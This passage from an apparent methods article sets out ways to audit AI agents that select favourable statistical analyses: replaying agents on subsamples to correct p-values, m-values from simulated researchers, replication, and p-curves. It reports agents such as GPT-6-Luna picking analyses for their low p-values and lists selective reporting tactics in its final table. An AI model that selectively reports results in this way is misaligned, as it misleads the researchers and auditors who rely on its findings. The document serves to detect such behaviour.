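1. The agent analyses the full data and reports one result. The auditor asks it to state its statistical model and the hypothesis it tested, and saves the code that calculates the p-value.
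2. The auditor draws many random subsamples from the data, without using any data point twice in the same subsample.
3. The saved code calculates a p-value for each subsample. The auditor puts the subsamples with a p-value no higher than the original one in a "favourable" group and the others in a second group.
4. The auditor resets the agent, gives it one subsample with the original instructions, and lets it choose an analysis from scratch. This happens many times for each group.
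5. The auditor counts how often the agent chooses the original analysis again.

If p is the reported p-value, a₁ is the share of replays in the favourable group that return to the original analysis, and a₀ is the share in the other group, then

selection multiplier = a₁ ÷ [p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀]

corrected p-value = p × selection multiplier

The multiplier is how often the agent chooses the analysis when it looks good, divided by how often the agent chooses it overall. If the results don't affect the choice, a₁ and a₀ are equal, the multiplier is 1 and the p-value stays the same. If the agent chooses the analysis only when it looks good, a₀ is zero and the corrected p-value is 1.

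In one example, an imaginary pro-immigration think tank asked GPT-6-Luna for the most compelling finding about immigration and support for welfare. The agent tried six outcomes and chose the one with the "clearest negative estimate", which had a p-value of 0.0123. In the replays, it chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples (15.8%) and 32 of 500 others (6.4%). The multiplier is therefore 2.42 and the corrected p-value is 0.030, so the result remains significant even though the agent selected it.

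In a second, less clear example, the correction raised GPT-6-Luna's p-value on the minimum wage study's data from 0.025 to 0.043. Because the number of replays was limited, the corrected value could have been as high as 0.052, so the researchers no longer counted the result as significant.

They also measured how often the correction works. In the simulated job-support trials, they replayed GPT-6-Luna 240 times for each reported analysis:

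| True effect on employment | Significant by the agent's own p-value | Significant after correction | Significant when the agent's analysis was run on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 2.0% | 4–6% |
| 6.2 percentage points | 100% | 49.5% | 67.9% |
| 9.6 percentage points | 100% | 87.9% | 98.0% |

With 640 replays, the false-positive rate after correction was 5.1%, close to the intended 5%, and on the three real experiments with no true effect it was 5.9%. The correction therefore removed nearly all the false findings but also missed about half of the smaller real effects. Testing the agent's chosen analysis on new data found more of these effects. A laboratory that can make new runs should usually do so instead of correcting the old p-value.

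Agents' own corrections were much less consistent. On the minimum wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted the 26 analyses it had tried and adjusted its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On subsamples of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194. Replay gave a corrected value of 0.053.

### When the replay correction is valid

The correction assumes that the saved p-value is valid for an analysis chosen in advance, that the agent describes its analysis truthfully, and that the comparison between analyses is accurate. It also assumes that the operator wrote the prompt without first looking at the data, because the auditor can replay the agent but not the operator.

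The method also works only if the agent chooses the original analysis again in enough replays. In the simulated trials without an effect, the agent did so in only about 10% of favourable replays and 0.3% of the others. For 19 of 99 analyses, it never chose the original again, even after 640 replays, so the method gave no estimate.

Another assumption is that the results influence the agent the same way on small subsamples as on the full data. This can fail if another pattern is clear enough in the full data to attract the agent but too faint to see in a subsample, and more replays would not fix the error.

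The method's most important assumption for a closed-loop system is that the data points are independent. Each run in a search depends on earlier results, so a random subsample of runs is not a smaller version of the same campaign. The auditor could apply the method to a final test with a fixed, randomised design, but a laboratory may still have too little data. The simulated trials had 2,000 participants and subsamples of 200. The same proportion of the invented campaign's 80 test runs would be only eight, too few for most analyses.

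Replays cost less than laboratory work, but at $1.68 each, 640 would still cost about $1,100. The researchers found that using a small pilot to choose how best to divide the replays between the two groups cut the number needed for the same precision by a factor of three to five.

### Compare the result with other reasonable analyses

Miao and colleagues propose a different measure, the m-value, which shows how extreme a result is among reasonable analyses of the same data:

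m-value = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one, share at or above it)

A procedure called Agentic Bootstrap builds a comparison group of analyses. A language model writes descriptions of researchers with opposing and neutral views. Many agents then analyse the data from each point of view, and the system logs every analysis they try, including those they would normally discard. An AI reviewer removes analyses with major errors, and the rest form the comparison group. For a question about immigration and welfare, 60 agents produced about 6,000 analyses, of which 4,392 remained. This cost about $100, and the same group can be reused for every claim about that question.

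The middle 95% of these analyses gave effects ranging from 5.3 standard errors below zero to 2.9 above it. Of the analyses that human teams had reported, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had chosen at random.

An ordinary p-value is based on how the result would vary with new data under a fixed analysis, while the m-value is based on how it varies across different analyses of the same data. The replay correction tests whether the agent's choice of analysis changes with the data.

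The answers can differ. Gunsilius and colleagues calculated an m-value of 0.23 for GPT-6-Luna's immigration result, since about 12% of 811 comparison analyses were at least as negative. The result was unremarkable among other analyses, although the replays showed that the agent had selected it partly for its low p-value. Conversely, a correct analysis chosen in advance could have a very low m-value if most other analyses ignore an important source of error.

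The m-value also depends on the choice of simulated researchers. Adding agents with extreme views would make an extreme result look more typical. When Miao and colleagues replaced Claude with a GPT model, 93% of the human analyses stayed on the same side of an m-value of 0.05. But the assigned views have little effect on newer models, whose analyses may therefore cover a narrower range.

In a laboratory, the m-value is most useful for measurements that can be analysed in many ways, such as full spectra. It cannot detect excluded runs or a faulty instrument, because every agent analyses the same data.

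### Repeat the main result independently

The most convincing test is for another group to repeat the experiment with fresh reagents, a different measurement method and separate software. The group should decide how to analyze the data beforehand and count every valid run. Any selection in the original campaign then can't affect the new result.

A repeat needs enough runs to detect the true effect. If the additive in the invented campaign really raised the yield by 2.5 points, a new test with 40 runs in each group would give a significant result only 61% of the time. For an 80% chance, the second laboratory needs 63 runs in each group. If the true effect is 0.7 points, it needs about 800 in each group. The first three checks would therefore save a lot of work by showing that the reported effect was too large.

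When a repeat fails, the auditor still doesn't know which step went wrong, and the failure could also come from a difference between the laboratories. Even a successful repeat doesn't show that the original campaign was unbiased, because a bad method can lead to a true conclusion.

### What a set of published p-values can show

Outsiders often have only the published results. In 2014, Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons introduced the p-curve, a test of whether a set of significant results contains real effects. It uses only p-values below 0.05. If none of the effects exist and nobody has p-hacked, these p-values are spread evenly, so half are below 0.025. If the effects are real and each study had an 80% chance of detecting its effect, about 89% are below 0.025. A cluster just under 0.05 suggests that researchers kept trying analyses until one was significant.

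If 20 independent results were significant and there were no real effects, 15 or more of the p-values would fall below 0.025 only about 2% of the time. But a single campaign usually has one main p-value, so there is no distribution to examine. An outsider could learn nothing about the invented campaign's 12 excluded runs from its p-value of 0.025. Many optimization campaigns report no p-value at all. Testing many results from the same campaign does not solve the problem, because the results share samples and each run depends on earlier ones.

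The p-curve can also miss the kind of p-hacking that suits an agent. Suppose an agent tests 20 useless additives and always reports the lowest p-value. Then 62% of its significant p-values will be below 0.025, which looks like weak evidence of real effects.

A related test compares a laboratory's success rate with the rate expected from its experiments' statistical power. If ten campaigns each had a 60% chance of detecting a real effect, all ten would succeed only 0.6% of the time. A perfect published record would then suggest that the laboratory left out some failures, but it wouldn't show which of the published results are wrong.

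Replaying an agent many times can supply the many p-values that a single analysis lacks. When Gunsilius and colleagues replayed GPT-6-Luna about 3,000 times on subsamples of the minimum wage data, its reported p-values clustered just below 0.05. For comparison, they applied a single saved analysis to the same subsamples. The cluster came mostly from the agent switching to other analyses, including ones that used other measures of employment.

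### Which test reveals which kind of selection

An auditor who suspects a particular fault can start with the records and tests for it:

| Kind of selection | Records needed | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing runs that could not refute the hypothesis | Predictions and rejected alternatives, saved before each run | Count the runs on which a rival predicted a different result; make random check runs |
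| Leaving out runs | Identifiers, robot log, reagent use and raw files | Reconcile the counts |
| Leaving out whole campaigns | Public registry and the robot's log for the full period | Compare registered campaigns with published ones |
| Excluding unwelcome results | Raw files, sensor readings and reason codes | Compare excluded runs with kept ones; replay the decision with the opposite result |
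| Repeating only disappointing runs | Time-ordered runs, with each repeat linked to its original | Compare how often high and low readings led to a repeat |
| Stopping at a lucky moment | Registered stopping rule and the time of every analysis | Compare the planned and actual stopping points; run null campaigns |
| Reading a measurement as the expected answer | Raw instrument files and the targets given to the software | Re-read a sample blind; use decoy targets; measure with a second method |
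| Choosing a favourable analysis | Every analysis tried, and the agent's model, prompt and starting notes | Run null campaigns; replay the agent on subsamples; calculate an m-value |
| Reporting the luckiest recipe | Readings for every candidate | Repeat the winner and count only the new runs |
| Stating a conclusion that the estimates do not support | Registered success test and all estimates | Apply the registered rule with a separate program |
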